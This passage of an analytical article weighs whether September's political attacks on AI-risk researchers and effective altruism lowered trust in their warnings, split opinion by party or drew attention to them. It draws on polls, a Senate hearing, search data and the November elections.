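The attacks could have lowered trust in the warnings. Experiments in other fields suggest that people believe a source less once they hear it has a stake in the matter, and the accusation reached a huge audience in September. But no published poll compares the same people's views of AI-risk researchers before and after the attacks. Even if trust fell, 64 per cent of voters still took the threat to humanity seriously, though that share might have been higher without the attacks.

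They could also have divided opinion by party. Trump clearly signalled to Republicans that AI risk was a hoax, but not everyone on his side followed him. Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, kept pressing for more oversight, and Humans First, which campaigned against AI companies among Trump's supporters, had grown out of a Center for AI Safety project, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*.

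The Republican senator Josh Hawley took part in a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" where METR's president and Kokotajlo testified. An observer who favours regulation, quoted by thezvi, found the hearing extremely bipartisan and heard one senator ask whether self-improving AI should be illegal. The observer's hopes for agreement may have influenced his impression, but the senators had chosen witnesses whom the administration's allies would call doomers. Even if some Republican senators moved away from Trump's view, Republican voters may have moved towards it.

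The third possibility is that the attacks drew attention to the warnings. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book predicting that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, used to struggle to get lawmakers to listen. He told New York magazine that when he went to Washington in September to meet one representative, about six came in with urgent questions.

The events were too close together for their timing to show which of these effects occurred. Coxon resigned on 9 September, Amodei published his essay on the 12th, Trump called AI risk a hoax on the 14th and the Defense Department posted its slogan by the 15th. A weekly poll would combine the effects of all four, and Soares's visitors could have been responding to any of them. Coxon's thread is the simplest explanation for most of the attention, because it reached a huge audience before Trump replied.

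Daily data would help a little. If a pollster had interviewed 1,000 people every day, and about a tenth had named AI as a leading concern, the margin of error for a day-to-day change would have been just under 3 points. That is precise enough to show whether concern jumped before or after Trump's remarks. But daily data still couldn't separate the effect of the remarks from that of the news about Coxon, which continued all week.

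Internet searches might be better evidence. Because the Defense Department attacked effective altruism by name, whereas Coxon warned about superintelligence, a surge in searches for "effective altruism" starting on 15 September would be good evidence that the attack had made people curious about the movement. Researchers would have to survey the people who searched to find out whether they then took its warnings more seriously.

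The November elections don't settle the question either. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Vance blamed the defeat on the war with Iran, relations with Israel and the cost of living, according to The Daily Beast's *Paranoid White House Busted Freaking Out at MAGA Enemies Within*. An issue that ranked 22nd in September is unlikely to have decided a national election, though it may have mattered in a few districts with a contested data centre.

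By 9 November, when AFP published its report, the New York Post had called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Robinson said the movement was "on an up" after several difficult years. Most of the people who travelled to its New York conference in October already supported the movement, so a good turnout suggests that the attacks had not frightened them off, but it is much weaker evidence about the voters the attacks were meant to reach.
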